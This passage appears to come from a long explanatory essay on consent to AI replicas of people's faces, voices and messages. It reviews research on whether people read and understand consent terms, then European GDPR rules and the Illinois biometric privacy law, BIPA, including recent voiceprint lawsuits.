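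The slides explained the key terms in simple words and pictures, and they produced the best scores. But the groups were small, and no design reliably beat plain text once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Parents with the plain text spent a median of ten seconds on it, so their low scores mostly reflect not reading. Parents with the slides spent a median of 70 seconds on them and saw the key terms twice, so their scores are better evidence of comprehension, and more than half still failed the first quiz. Some of them may have forgotten what they had read, because they couldn't see the text during the quiz.

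Parents who failed the quiz agreed about as often as those who passed. In the three designs with a single attempt, 107 of the 110 parents who failed gave consent, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. Ma and colleagues see this as a gap between agreement and understanding. But before these parents decided, the researchers had shown them the correct answers to the questions they got wrong, so some may have learned the terms then and not minded them. Either way, a company can't infer from a parent's "yes" that the parent understood the policy. Asking parents whether they understood wouldn't settle it, since 85% of the participants said they did. Synthesia's rule that speakers must make clear they understand what an avatar can do has the same weakness.

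Simpler wording helps only if the text contains the necessary information. In *Senseful Consense*, Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026) rewrote cookie banners from 200 websites in plain language. This lowered the reading level from college graduate to seventh grade on standard measures, which consider factors such as word difficulty, but it could not supply details that the original banners had left out. HeyGen's spoken consent sentence is also easy to read already, but it omits information that plainer wording wouldn't add.

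With behavioural data, people can also understand the words but misunderstand how the system works. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes earlier studies in which users thought ChatGPT worked like a search engine, or had mistaken expectations about opting out of training and deleting their data. A reader who understands the word "delete" may still not realise that a trained model can remain after its training data is deleted, as Alania-2's adapters do.

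### How buttons and defaults change the answer

Even people who know what they want may give a different answer if refusing takes more effort. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues had 40 people install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they normally visited. Each person saw eight designs, usually four times each. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. People could still refuse on a later page, but 93% of interactions ended on the first. People consented to a specific selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 responses.

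The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and all lived in the United States. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For one type of pop-up, the 95% confidence interval ran from 15 to 29 points. But larger experiments also found that design had a strong effect. Nouwens and colleagues cite work by Utz and others in which acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were already selected, while technical language made little difference. Those experiments involved more than 80,000 users, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023).

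Consent pop-ups have improved somewhat since then. In September 2019, half of the 680 British sites that Nouwens and colleagues examined had no "reject all" button anywhere. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) followed 2,400 sites for nine months and found that these buttons became 9.3 percentage points more common after enforcement action, while pre-ticked boxes became 4.8 points less common.

These percentages don't carry over directly to replicas, because a visitor who rejects cookies can usually still see the web page, while a user who refuses to let a company process their face can't get the avatar they came for. The results are more relevant to the extra permissions that companies attach, such as training and advertising. For instance, the cookie research suggests that few My Selfie users would have looked for Snapchat's advertising setting.

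Some services may not offer a separate choice about AI training. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which studies social media comments about harm from AI, quotes a user who had just discovered that getting one email feature meant letting the provider train language models on all their emails. This user understood the terms but couldn't accept the feature without the training. We can't tell from such comments how common the practice is.

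### Foreseeing what a replica will say

Ma and colleagues could mark their quiz because the policy already described what the app would collect and share. An equivalent quiz about what a replica will say would have no right answers at sign-up, because the output will depend partly on the person's data, but also on prompts that other people have yet to write and on models that the company may replace. People therefore can't know what their replica will say, even if they read more carefully and the terms are worded more clearly.

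Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, illustrate what they call the "scope problem" with an actor who records a voice for audiobook narration. Once a model of that voice exists, someone could use it to deliver hate speech, endorse a politician or give financial advice. They contrast this with medicine, where a patient agrees to a specific procedure with known risks, and knows who will perform it and when.

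One voice actor Sharma and colleagues interviewed had a similar experience. He was the original male voice of a large technology company's assistant, and his contract covered "any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later learned from his daughter and a friend that other companies were renting his voice. They used it in commercials, explainer videos and a video game, and he received no further pay. He regretted not having a lawyer review the contract. A lawyer could have warned him that the clause was dangerously broad and might have negotiated a limit or a higher fee, but would have been unlikely to predict the video game.

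People can't reliably predict the answers of a replica built from behavioural data by asking themselves what they would say. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a model given people's interviews predicted their value-laden decisions no better than baselines that knew nothing about them. The model's biases would also misrepresent people whose choices differ from the majority's. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), from the same project as the study by Peng and colleagues, found that twins tend to give more rational and better-informed answers than people do. A person who agrees to a replica because they trust their own judgement could therefore get one that judges differently.

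The company may not know what will happen either. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026), which discusses chatbots that imitate their own users, acknowledges that the true impact of the relationship between user and clone is still unknown. Even an honest company could not explain that impact on a consent form.

People can consent to more than they can list. Someone who takes a job doesn't know every task it will involve, but we usually still think the agreement is meaningful. An employee can object to each task as it comes up, though, whereas a replica works without the person present, so they may find out what it did only afterwards, or never. Limits can greatly reduce the uncertainty. A person can understand "training films for this company, for one year" without having seen any scripts. Uses are hardest to foresee under the broad, open-ended licences that many services rely on,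 because these rule out so little.

### Relying on something other than reading

People who skip the terms may be content to rely on the company's reputation, on the law, or on somebody else to read for them, so they aren't necessarily careless. Eight participants in the study by Nouwens and colleagues said they based their decision on how much they trusted the website or the companies involved, and on how sensitive the data were. The NameDrop students also had some reason for trust, because the researchers had told them that their university was working with the network, according to WTOP's *Social network requires giving up first-born; nobody notices* (2016). Missing the clause about handing over a child was harmless in practice, since no court would have enforced it, but the clause about sharing data with employers is a more realistic worry.

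Having someone else read the contract can work well. One voice actor told Sharma and colleagues about a contract he had barely looked at. His agent asked the client to confirm that it would not use the recording for AI, the client refused to confirm anything, and they turned the job down. But few of the actors had an agent, and an ordinary person making an avatar is even less likely to have one.

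Software might do some of this work for everyone else. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) tested an AI system that explains privacy policies and flags risks. People who used it understood the policies significantly better, particularly on sharing data with other companies, and more often avoided services that conflicted with their stated preferences. A similar tool could plausibly help with a replica company's terms by pointing out, for example, that a licence has no end date, though it couldn't predict what the licence holder will do.

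The evidence on whether people would refuse if they read more is mixed. Nearly all the parents who passed the quiz in a single attempt agreed anyway, which suggests that the terms didn't bother them, but the terms were for a children's learning app. In the first NameDrop experiment, students who declined the terms of service had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted. Reading may have put them off, or wary people may read more. Among the older adults, those who declined had not spent significantly longer reading than those who accepted.

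A company's reputation is a weaker guide for replicas than for most websites, because the company that builds the replica often doesn't decide how to use it, as with Synthesia's business accounts.

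## What makes consent valid under European data-protection law?

Some people who skip the terms count on the law to protect them, and on paper European law does this quite well. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies when a company handles personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, including voice recordings and old messages. The GDPR exempts purely private activity, so it probably doesn't cover someone who builds a chatbot of himself for his own amusement, but it does cover a company that sells such chatbots.

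A company needs a legal ground to use personal data. IDPC's *Conditions for Valid Consent*, guidance from Malta's data-protection regulator, lists the six that exist: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests. The controller has to pick the right one. Consent, contract and legitimate interests are the ones that matter for commercial replicas, so a company doesn't always have to ask. If it does rely on consent, the standard is strict:

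- Under Article 4(11), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear action.
- Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove the consent, keep the request apart from other matters, word it plainly, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing.
- Under Article 9, consent to the use of special-category data, such as health or political opinions, must also be explicit.

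Most of the detail on valid consent comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The Court gives binding rulings on what the GDPR means. The EDPB publishes guidance that doesn't bind courts but shows how regulators are likely to decide. Its main text on consent is *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

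### What each word rules out

Consent must be "unambiguous", so silence doesn't count. In 2013 the German company Planet49 ran an online prize draw with a pre-ticked box that let it place advertising cookies on entrants' devices. In 2019 the Court held that leaving the box ticked is not consent, because nobody can tell whether the person agreed, never read the text, or didn't notice the box. The same reasoning applies to any setting that a company switches on for its users, so a default like Snapchat's "See My Selfie in Ads" can't by itself supply valid consent in Europe. The EDPB's guidelines add that scrolling or swiping through a page isn't consent either.

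Consent must be specific, so agreeing to one thing does not count as agreeing to another. The Court therefore rejected Planet49's argument that entrants had accepted the cookies by pressing the button to take part in the draw. Likewise, pressing "create my avatar" is not consent to training other models on the footage. The guidelines give the example of a retailer that uses a single request to cover both marketing emails and sharing customers' details with other companies in its group. That consent is invalid because customers can't accept one without the other. In another example, a cable company that has permission to use viewing habits to suggest films needs new consent before it lets advertisers target viewers with the same data.

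For consent to be "informed", people need to know at least who the controller is, what each use is for, what kind of data the company will collect, and that they can withdraw consent. If several controllers rely on the same consent, the guidelines require the request to name all of them. A screen that names only Synthesia therefore gives too little information about the business customer behind the avatar. The IDPC also advises companies to avoid long policies full of legal text.

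Legal consent is in one respect easier to get than meaningful consent, because the company must provide this information clearly but doesn't have to check that anyone understood it. No rule requires a quiz like the one Ma and colleagues gave parents, and many parents who failed it could still have given valid consent if the request was clear enough.

A company does have to prove that the person agreed, though, which can be difficult when the agreement is buried in a contract. Orange Romania, a telephone company, kept copies of its customers' identity documents. Its contracts stated that customers had been informed and had agreed to this, and its sales staff ticked the relevant box before the customer signed. In 2020 the Court held that neither the tick nor the signature proved consent without some sign that the customer had read and understood the clause. The Court also objected that customers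 who refused had to sign an extra form recording their refusal, and that the contract's wording could mislead customers into thinking they had to agree to get phone service, when they did not.

The ruling makes it harder for any company to rely on a sentence like "you acknowledge that you have read and accepted these terms". A separate box that the user ticks personally is easier to defend, because ticking it is at least the user's own act.

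"Freely given" is the hardest of the four conditions to apply. Article 7(4) requires regulators and courts to consider whether a company requires users to consent to data use that its service doesn't need. The guidelines describe a photo-editing app that won't run unless users share their location and accept targeted advertising. Editing photos requires neither, so the consent isn't freely given. The company can't defend itself by saying that users could go to a competitor, because they must be able to refuse and still use this service.

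The Court went further in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which arose after Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from other sites and apps unless they consented. The Court held that people can give valid consent even to a dominant company, but that its dominance counts against validity, since users may have no alternative service. Users must be free to refuse individual uses of their data that aren't necessary for the contract without giving up the whole service. The company should therefore offer an equivalent version without those uses, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The Court didn't say what fee would be appropriate, and a high one would leave most people with little choice.

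For replicas, whether consent is freely given depends on what else the company requires the person to accept. Asking for a voice recording isn't coercive if the company needs it to copy the voice. But consent may not be freely given if the company refuses to make the copy unless the person also lets it use the recording to train models for other customers. People can also feel pressure to agree because of who is asking, most obviously when it is their employer.

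Explicit consent requires an express statement, which under the guidelines can be a signed form, an electronic form or a recorded oral statement. In the guidelines' examples, "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data" is explicit consent, but "It is clear to me that my data will be processed" is not, because a person can understand that something will happen and still object to it. The spoken scripts that avatar companies use are a suitable form for explicit consent. Synthesia requires speakers to show they understand what an avatar can do, but that would not be enough unless they also agreed to the use of sensitive data.

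### Why a company might avoid asking

Consent is an awkward foundation for a business. Users can withdraw it at any time without giving a reason, every new purpose may need a new request, and a badly designed screen can make thousands of agreements worthless at once. So companies often look for another ground:

| Ground | What the company must show | How the person can stop the processing |
|---|---|---|
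| Consent | The person validly agreed | Withdraw at any time |
| Contract | It can't deliver what the person ordered without the data | End the contract |
| Legitimate interests | It has a lawful interest, needs the data for it, and the person's interests don't outweigh it | Object for reasons to do with their own situation; the company can continue if it has compelling grounds |

Contract is a narrow legal basis for using personal data. A company can't make a use necessary just by putting it in the terms. In the Meta case, the Court required the use to be objectively indispensable to a purpose that is integral to the contract. It doubted that even personalised content on a social network passed this test, though such content may be useful. An ordinary replica service has a better argument. If someone orders a chatbot that writes as they do, the company obviously needs some of their writing,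 but it doesn't need to use that writing to train a model for everybody else.

Legitimate interests is more flexible, and HeyGen relies on it for some of its training in Europe. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out how regulators should test such a claim for AI models:

1. The company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
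2. It must need the personal data for this interest. If a less intrusive method would do, or less data, the claim fails.
3. The person's interests and rights must not override the company's. Regulators consider the kind of data, the likely consequences, and what the person could reasonably expect.

Replica companies will have the most trouble with the third step. Reasonable expectations depend on factors such as the relationship between the person and the company, where the data came from, and what the company might later do with the model. Someone who uploads a video to get an avatar may expect engineers to look at it if the lips don't match the words. They have less reason to expect the company to use their face to train other people's avatars. An easy way to object before training starts would help the company's case, though failing to object would not count as consent. Building a usable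 copy of a named person without asking them, just because the company wants one, seems very hard to justify.

Article 9 forbids the use of sensitive, or "special-category", data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but contract and legitimate interests are not. The consent guidelines give the example of a company that makes sports goggles with prescription lenses. It can't make them without health data about the customer's eyes, but it still needs explicit consent. That consent is freely given because anyone who prefers not to share a prescription can buy standard goggles. A replica service that works from private messages is in much the same position.

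Under the guidelines, a company that asks for consent also can't switch to claiming a legitimate interest if the consent turns out to be invalid. It has to choose its legal ground before it collects the data, and tell people which one it chose.

### The model is personal data too

In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is personal data. If a trained replica counted as anonymous, the GDPR would stop applying as soon as the company deleted the recordings.

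The EDPB said regulators must decide case by case whether most models are anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, by direct extraction or by asking it questions, is insignificant. But models that developers build specifically to provide information about the people in the training data can't be anonymous. The board's first example is "a generative model fine-tuned on the voice recordings of an individual" to mimic that person's voice.

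A fine-tuned voice replica fits that description. The adapters that Alania-2 keeps after deleting the uploaded recordings would therefore remain personal data in Europe, and every GDPR protection that applied to the recordings also applies to the adapters.

The board's second example is any model designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. A chatbot trained on its owner's messages to answer as them would probably qualify, though the board didn't discuss one. A prompted replica is a clearer case, since its text file about the person is plainly personal data. The board also recognises that personal data taken from a model can be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically, so a replica's wrong guess about its owner's politics could still be personal data.

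The opinion also considers what happens if a company trained its model unlawfully, as it would have if it relied on invalid consent:

- If the same company goes on using the model, regulators decide case by case how far the original fault affects the later use.
- If another company takes the model over, regulators should ask whether that company properly checked how the developer had obtained the data.
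- If someone has made the model truly anonymous in the meantime, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the original fault shouldn't affect it.

A business that rents avatars from a vendor therefore has a reason to ask what the people in them agreed to. The third route doesn't work for a replica company, because a replica has to relate to a real person.

The opinion advises regulators, who should take "utmost account" of it, but a court could still disagree. I would be surprised if one did on the voice example, because a file whose only function is to sound like one person seems clearly to relate to that person.

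### Duties that remain after a yes

Valid consent lets a company start work on a replica, but the company must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. Under the consent guidelines, a person's agreement can't justify collecting data the company doesn't need. Several other duties affect how a company may build and run a replica.

Purpose limitation means that the company must name its purposes when it collects the data and can't later use the data for something incompatible with them. "To improve our services" is probably too vague to count as a purpose. Under Article 6(4), whether a new use is compatible depends on factors such as how closely it relates to the old one, the context in which the company got the data, how sensitive the data are, what the new use could do to the person, and what safeguards exist. Nearly all of these would weigh against moving a voice from an audiobook to a political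 advert. If the company relied on consent, it will normally have to ask again.

It may also have to ask again if the technology changes. Under the guidelines, consent lapses when the processing changes considerably. Replacing the model behind a chatbot with a slightly better one probably doesn't count, but upgrading a writing assistant to hold phone calls in its owner's voice probably does.

Data minimisation limits the company to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary. More data might always improve a replica a little, which tempts builders to ask for everything, but they can measure the improvement. Park and colleagues did so when they cut most of each interview and lost little accuracy. A company that demands ten hours of recordings should be able to show why it needs that much.

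Storage limitation applies separately to the recordings, the voiceprint, the adapter and the finished videos. The company may keep each one in identifiable form only as long as it needs it for the stated purpose. A "perpetual" licence gives the company permission to use the content, but the company must still justify keeping the personal data in it.

How accurate a replica needs to be depends on its purpose. A comic avatar doesn't have to reflect its owner's real opinions, but if a company sells a twin as a prediction of how one customer or patient will decide, its errors are errors about that person. Twins that match their owners as weakly as Peng and colleagues' did would be a poor basis for any decision about an individual. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but correcting a tendency encoded in a model's parameters is much harder than correcting a wrong birthday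 in a text file.

Fairness is the vaguest of these principles. It covers uses that would mislead people or harm them in ways they had no reason to expect, even when the formal requirements are met. For example, letting an insurer question a person's replica about habits that person had declined to disclose would clearly be unfair.

Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into the product and its default settings. By default, a company may use only the data it needs for each purpose, and it may not make that data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person the data is about chooses to. A new replica should therefore start out private, with optional training and sharing switched off.

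Finally, Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. European regulators have published nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. A chatbot made from private messages shows at least two, because it uses highly personal data and applies technology in an innovative way. The company must describe what it plans, explain why it needs the data, assess the risks and say how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the regulator before it starts. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, though, so the person deciding whether to consent usually won't see it.

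### An example: five years of messages

Suppose a service offers a chatbot that writes like its user, and asks for the last five years of the user's messages to build it.

Over five years of messages, almost anyone will have mentioned an illness, a vote or a religious belief. In the Meta case, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. The service therefore needs explicit consent for the archive, even though it could have argued that it needed the messages to perform its contract if they had all been ordinary.

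A company that builds chatbot replicas of its users from their messages could ask for consent with one of three screens. On the first, the user creates an account and accepts general terms, which include a clause allowing the company to use messages for "AI features". The second has a single empty box: "I agree that my messages may be used to build my chatbot, train AI models and be shared with partners." Users can't continue without ticking it. The third asks separate questions about the replica, training and sharing. The default answer to each is "no", and the chatbot works for people who say yes only to the first.

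| Requirement | General terms | One bundled box | Separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Fails: opening an account isn't a clear yes to being copied | Passes: the user ticks an empty box | Passes |
| Specific | Fails | Fails: one tick covers three purposes | Passes if each purpose is narrow |
| Informed | Fails: the clause is vague and hard to find | Fails: "partners" could be anyone | Passes if it names the recipients and explains each use |
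| Freely given | Fails: no account without the clause | Fails: no chatbot without training and sharing | Passes if refusing the extras costs nothing |
| Explicit | Fails | Fails: the text doesn't mention sensitive data | Passes if the user expressly agrees to the use of sensitive messages |
| Provable | Shows only that someone opened an account | Shows a tick, but not what the user wanted | Shows each answer, if the company also saves the wording |
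| Easy to withdraw | Fails if the user has to close the account | Fails if withdrawing takes more than unticking the box | Passes if each choice has its own switch |

The clause on the first screen has no effect as consent, even though the user accepted it. Under Article 7(2), any part of a declaration that infringes the GDPR isn't binding.

The bundled box looks much less misleading because it is short, mentions the chatbot and requires the user to act, but the consent is still likely to be invalid for all three purposes. One tick for all three doesn't show that the user agreed to any of them separately. That includes building the chatbot, which users probably did want.

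The third screen can pass, but much depends on its wording. It should be blunt enough to put some people off, such as "I consent to this company using my messages, including what they reveal about my health, beliefs and sex life, to build a chatbot that writes as me". The company should also state who will be able to talk to the chatbot. It doesn't have to predict what the chatbot will say, since that isn't possible.

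Even then, the company has to justify using five years of messages. It could start with one year, test whether older messages improve the chatbot, and let users leave out conversations or whole periods of their lives. How long it can keep the messages depends on the chatbot's design. A chatbot that looks up old messages for each reply, like the one built by Wellyanto and colleagues, needs the archive for as long as it runs. A fine-tuned chatbot might let the company delete the messages after training, although the model would still be personal data. The user also can't consent on behalf of the other people who wrote to them.

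### The Digital Omnibus

The European Union may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included amendments to the GDPR and later deadlines for the EU's AI Act. The new deadlines have been in force since July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The GDPR amendments are still a proposal.

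The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament's position in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. On 7 December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because its largest group, the EPP, was divided.

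The most important change for replicas is a new article on AI. The Commission's version, Article 88c, would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests when they develop and operate AI systems. According to a Council of the EU paper, its safeguards include greater transparency and an unconditional right to object. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states' draft rejected the article. By October it was back, renumbered as Article 88bis.

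How much this would change is disputed. In *AI*, noyb, the privacy group led by Max Schrems, called the October text a "digital expropriation" that would make nearly any use of personal data for AI lawful. It also complained that the text merely refers to people's existing right to object, which is weaker than an unconditional one. noyb campaigns against the proposal and may be interpreting it too pessimistically. KIberblick points out that AI companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, so the article would settle a legal argument more than create a new practice. Settling that argument in the companies' favour would still be a real change, because at present they risk losing it.

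In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent, Kitson (2026) reported in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*.

In the example of the five years of messages, the company would drop the training question first. It could then train its models unless the user objected, switching from opt-in to opt-out. It might even try to build the chatbot on the same legal ground, since the article covers operating AI systems as well as developing them.

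Sensitive data would remain an obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one. The Commission also proposed a new exception to Article 9 for AI, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states' version would allow some use of sensitive data in training, with safeguards. The Commission designed its exception for sensitive details that end up in a training set despite efforts to keep them out, and companies would have to remove them or stop them from appearing in the output. This suits a general model much better than a replica, which is supposed to retain sensitive details about its owner, such as a diabetes diagnosis.

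The member states did reject one of the Commission's other ideas, a narrower definition of personal data. That definition would have made little difference to the replica itself, because a company that copies a particular customer knows who that customer is.

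## Does the law protect behaviour as well as faces and voices?

In Europe, the GDPR protects a person's archived messages as well as their face and voice. But its strictest rules apply only to certain kinds of data, and most laws written specifically for replicas cover only how a person looks and sounds. A company may therefore be able to copy how someone argues without permission, even where it needs written permission to measure their face.

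### Biometric data in Europe

The EU's definition of biometric data, in Article 4(14) of the GDPR, includes behaviour. PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, divides the definition into four conditions: the data must be personal data, result from "specific technical processing", relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. *Key data protection concepts*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, shows that Britain kept the same wording after leaving the EU.

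In the GDPR's definition of biometric data, "behavioural" usually refers to habits of the body, such as a person's walk or typing rhythm. According to Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, the definition attaches the same consequences to these as to physical features. A typing rhythm that identifies someone is therefore biometric data, just as a fingerprint is.

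Whether data counts as biometric depends partly on how it is processed. A photograph becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that allows unique identification, and a voice recording becomes biometric data when software turns it into a voiceprint. Writing style might also qualify. Software can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymous text from its word choice, sentence length and punctuation, and a profile of those habits would fit the wording of Article 4(14) if it were accurate enough to single out one person. There seems to be no European ruling on this.

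Article 9 normally requires explicit consent, but it covers even biometric data only when a company uses them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. An avatar company typically compares a recording of a face or voice with the consent video to check that both show the same person, which is identification, so Article 9 applies. The company then builds the replica in order to produce new speech or video. On a literal reading, Article 9 covers the identity check but not the cloning. HeyGen's limited promise of explicit consent in Europe follows this reading.

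An audience recognising a voice is different from a company using measurements to establish whose voice it is, even if a replica is useless unless people recognise it as one particular person. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants treat voice data as inherently biometric but still link Article 9 to the purpose of identifying someone. A court could interpret Article 9 more broadly, so a cautious company would ask for explicit consent anyway. Where Article 9 doesn't apply, the replica is still personal data, but the company can rely on a legal ground other than consent.

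### Sensitive facts in ordinary data

Messages can also come under Article 9 because of what a reader can infer from them. The leading case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests. The national ethics commission published such declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't on the list of special-category data, but most readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. In 2022 the Court of Justice therefore held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data.

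The Court later applied this reasoning to shopping in a 2024 case about a German pharmacist who sold through Amazon. It held that orders for non-prescription medicines were health data, even though a customer might have been buying for somebody else. In the Meta case, it held that Article 9 applies regardless of whether the inference is correct or the company wanted the sensitive information.

So whether a voiceprint falls under Article 9 depends on the company's purpose, but a message that reveals an illness is covered whatever the purpose. If someone writes "can't do Tuesday, I have dialysis", any company that later imports the conversation receives health data, even if it only wanted to learn how they punctuate. A replica can also create sensitive data. If a company asked one how its owner votes, Article 9 would very likely still apply even though the answer might be wrong.

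Somewhat oddly, a chatbot made from someone's messages will often need explicit consent, while a clone of their voice may not. A model that had learned only punctuation and favourite phrases would reveal much less about the person, but builders can't easily separate style from content, since both come from the same texts.

The Court hasn't clearly said which inferences count. A grocery order can suggest a religion or a pregnancy, and if every such hint counted, companies would need explicit consent for much of their ordinary business. Future rulings may narrow the principle for weak hints, but it would still clearly cover five years of private messages.

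### Illinois and its closed list

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and the law that companies there fear most is a state law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Illinois passed it in 2008, soon after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint. Customers had reason to worry about who would get their fingerprints, which they couldn't replace as they could a bank card.

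BIPA protects a fixed list of "biometric identifiers": retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also protects information derived from these and used to identify someone. The act excludes photographs, written signatures and "writing samples". Lawmakers in 2008 were presumably thinking of handwriting, but the words would also exclude an archive of emails. Typing rhythm and a person's decisions aren't on the list of identifiers.

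For anything on the list, BIPA requires quite a lot:

- The company must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data. It must destroy them once their purpose is fulfilled, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.
- Before collecting the data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release.
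- It needs consent to disclose the data to others, with a few exceptions.
- It may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data, even with consent.

A written release under BIPA can be a tick box with an electronic signature, and employers can make it a condition of employment, so it is easier to obtain than explicit consent under the GDPR. But people can enforce BIPA themselves, claiming $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. They don't have to show actual harm, as the Illinois Supreme Court confirmed in 2019 in a case about a theme park that took a teenager's thumbprint.

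In 2023 the same court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. The defendant, the hamburger chain White Castle, had scanned employees' fingerprints each time they used its computers, and estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. Illinois amended the act in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once when a company unlawfully collects the same identifier from them by the same method, however many scans it makes. For 9,500 people this comes to between $9.5 million and $47.5 million. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature is enough for a release.

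Texas has a similar law that covers voiceprints, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in 2024, and Google paid $1.375 billion the following year over face and voice data from its photo and assistant products, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026).

California's consumer privacy law goes further on behaviour. It counts keystroke patterns as biometric information when a business uses them to establish identity, and it treats the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient. But businesses mostly don't need adults' consent in advance. Instead, people can tell a business to limit certain uses of their sensitive data.

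### When does a recording become a voiceprint?

In May 2026 a group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions under BIPA (Meisel, *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*, 2026). *BIPA AI Class Action*, by their law firm Loevy & Loevy, lists the defendants as Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The plaintiffs allege that the companies trained AI on their published recordings without permission. Independent musicians have brought similar cases against Google and the music generators Suno and Uncharted Labs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026).

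All these cases depend on whether the companies took voiceprints. BIPA doesn't protect recordings themselves, and the plaintiffs' law firm acknowledges that some tools transcribe speech without creating a biometric identifier.

Courts have mostly asked whether the data could identify someone. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta in a case brought by Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account but appeared in friends' photos. Facebook had turned each face into a string of numbers to compare with its users' faces. The court accepted evidence that these numbers could not identify non-users, so it held that they were not biometric identifiers.

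Meta did less well in *Delgado v. Meta*, a proposed class action over voice data, where a federal court in California refused to end the case before trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes from the ruling that voice data that could identify someone create a legal risk for employers, even if they never use the data to identify anyone. This makes BIPA broader than Article 9 of the GDPR, under which the company's purpose is decisive. The court didn't decide whether Meta had taken voiceprints, and the case was still pending in May 2026, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026).

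An earlier case against McDonald's shows how plaintiffs can overcome an early challenge to their claim without seeing a company's code. A customer alleged that McDonald's AI drive-through system had taken his voiceprint. The company replied that the system only recognised words. In 2022 a federal court in Illinois let the claim proceed, partly because a patent application described technology that extracted features such as pitch to work out things about the speaker.

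For a voice replica, this test seems fairly easy to meet. A cloning system has to capture what distinguishes one speaker from another, and the makers of Alania-2 measured its success by comparing voiceprints. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) makes this argument bluntly, saying of the voiceprint, "It is the product." The phrase may also be meant to invoke BIPA's ban on profiting from biometric data, since federal courts have tended to apply the ban where a company's product passes on the data themselves. If a court accepted the argument, even a signed release might not protect a company that sells voice clones.

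The plaintiffs have a harder task with general models. A company can train a speech model on thousands of recordings without deliberately storing a profile of each speaker, so the plaintiffs would need evidence that training still produced something that could identify them. They must also show that the conduct took place mainly in Illinois. A complaint contains one side's allegations, so these cases don't yet establish that any of the nine companies broke the law.

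Courts may never answer the question, because companies tend to settle first. Facebook paid $650 million over its face-tagging feature and Google about $100 million over the one in Google Photos. Other cases never reach a judge's decision on the biometric claim. When users of Lensa, an app that turned selfies into AI avatars, sued its maker under BIPA in 2023, a federal court sent them to private arbitration because they had accepted terms that required it. Clicking to accept terms can keep a dispute about copying out of court, even though it is poor evidence of consent to the copying.

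### A chatbot without a face or voice

Several American states have passed laws specifically about digital replicas. Their definitions differ in detail, but they generally cover voice and appearance:

- Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) protects a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness, and "voice" includes a simulation.
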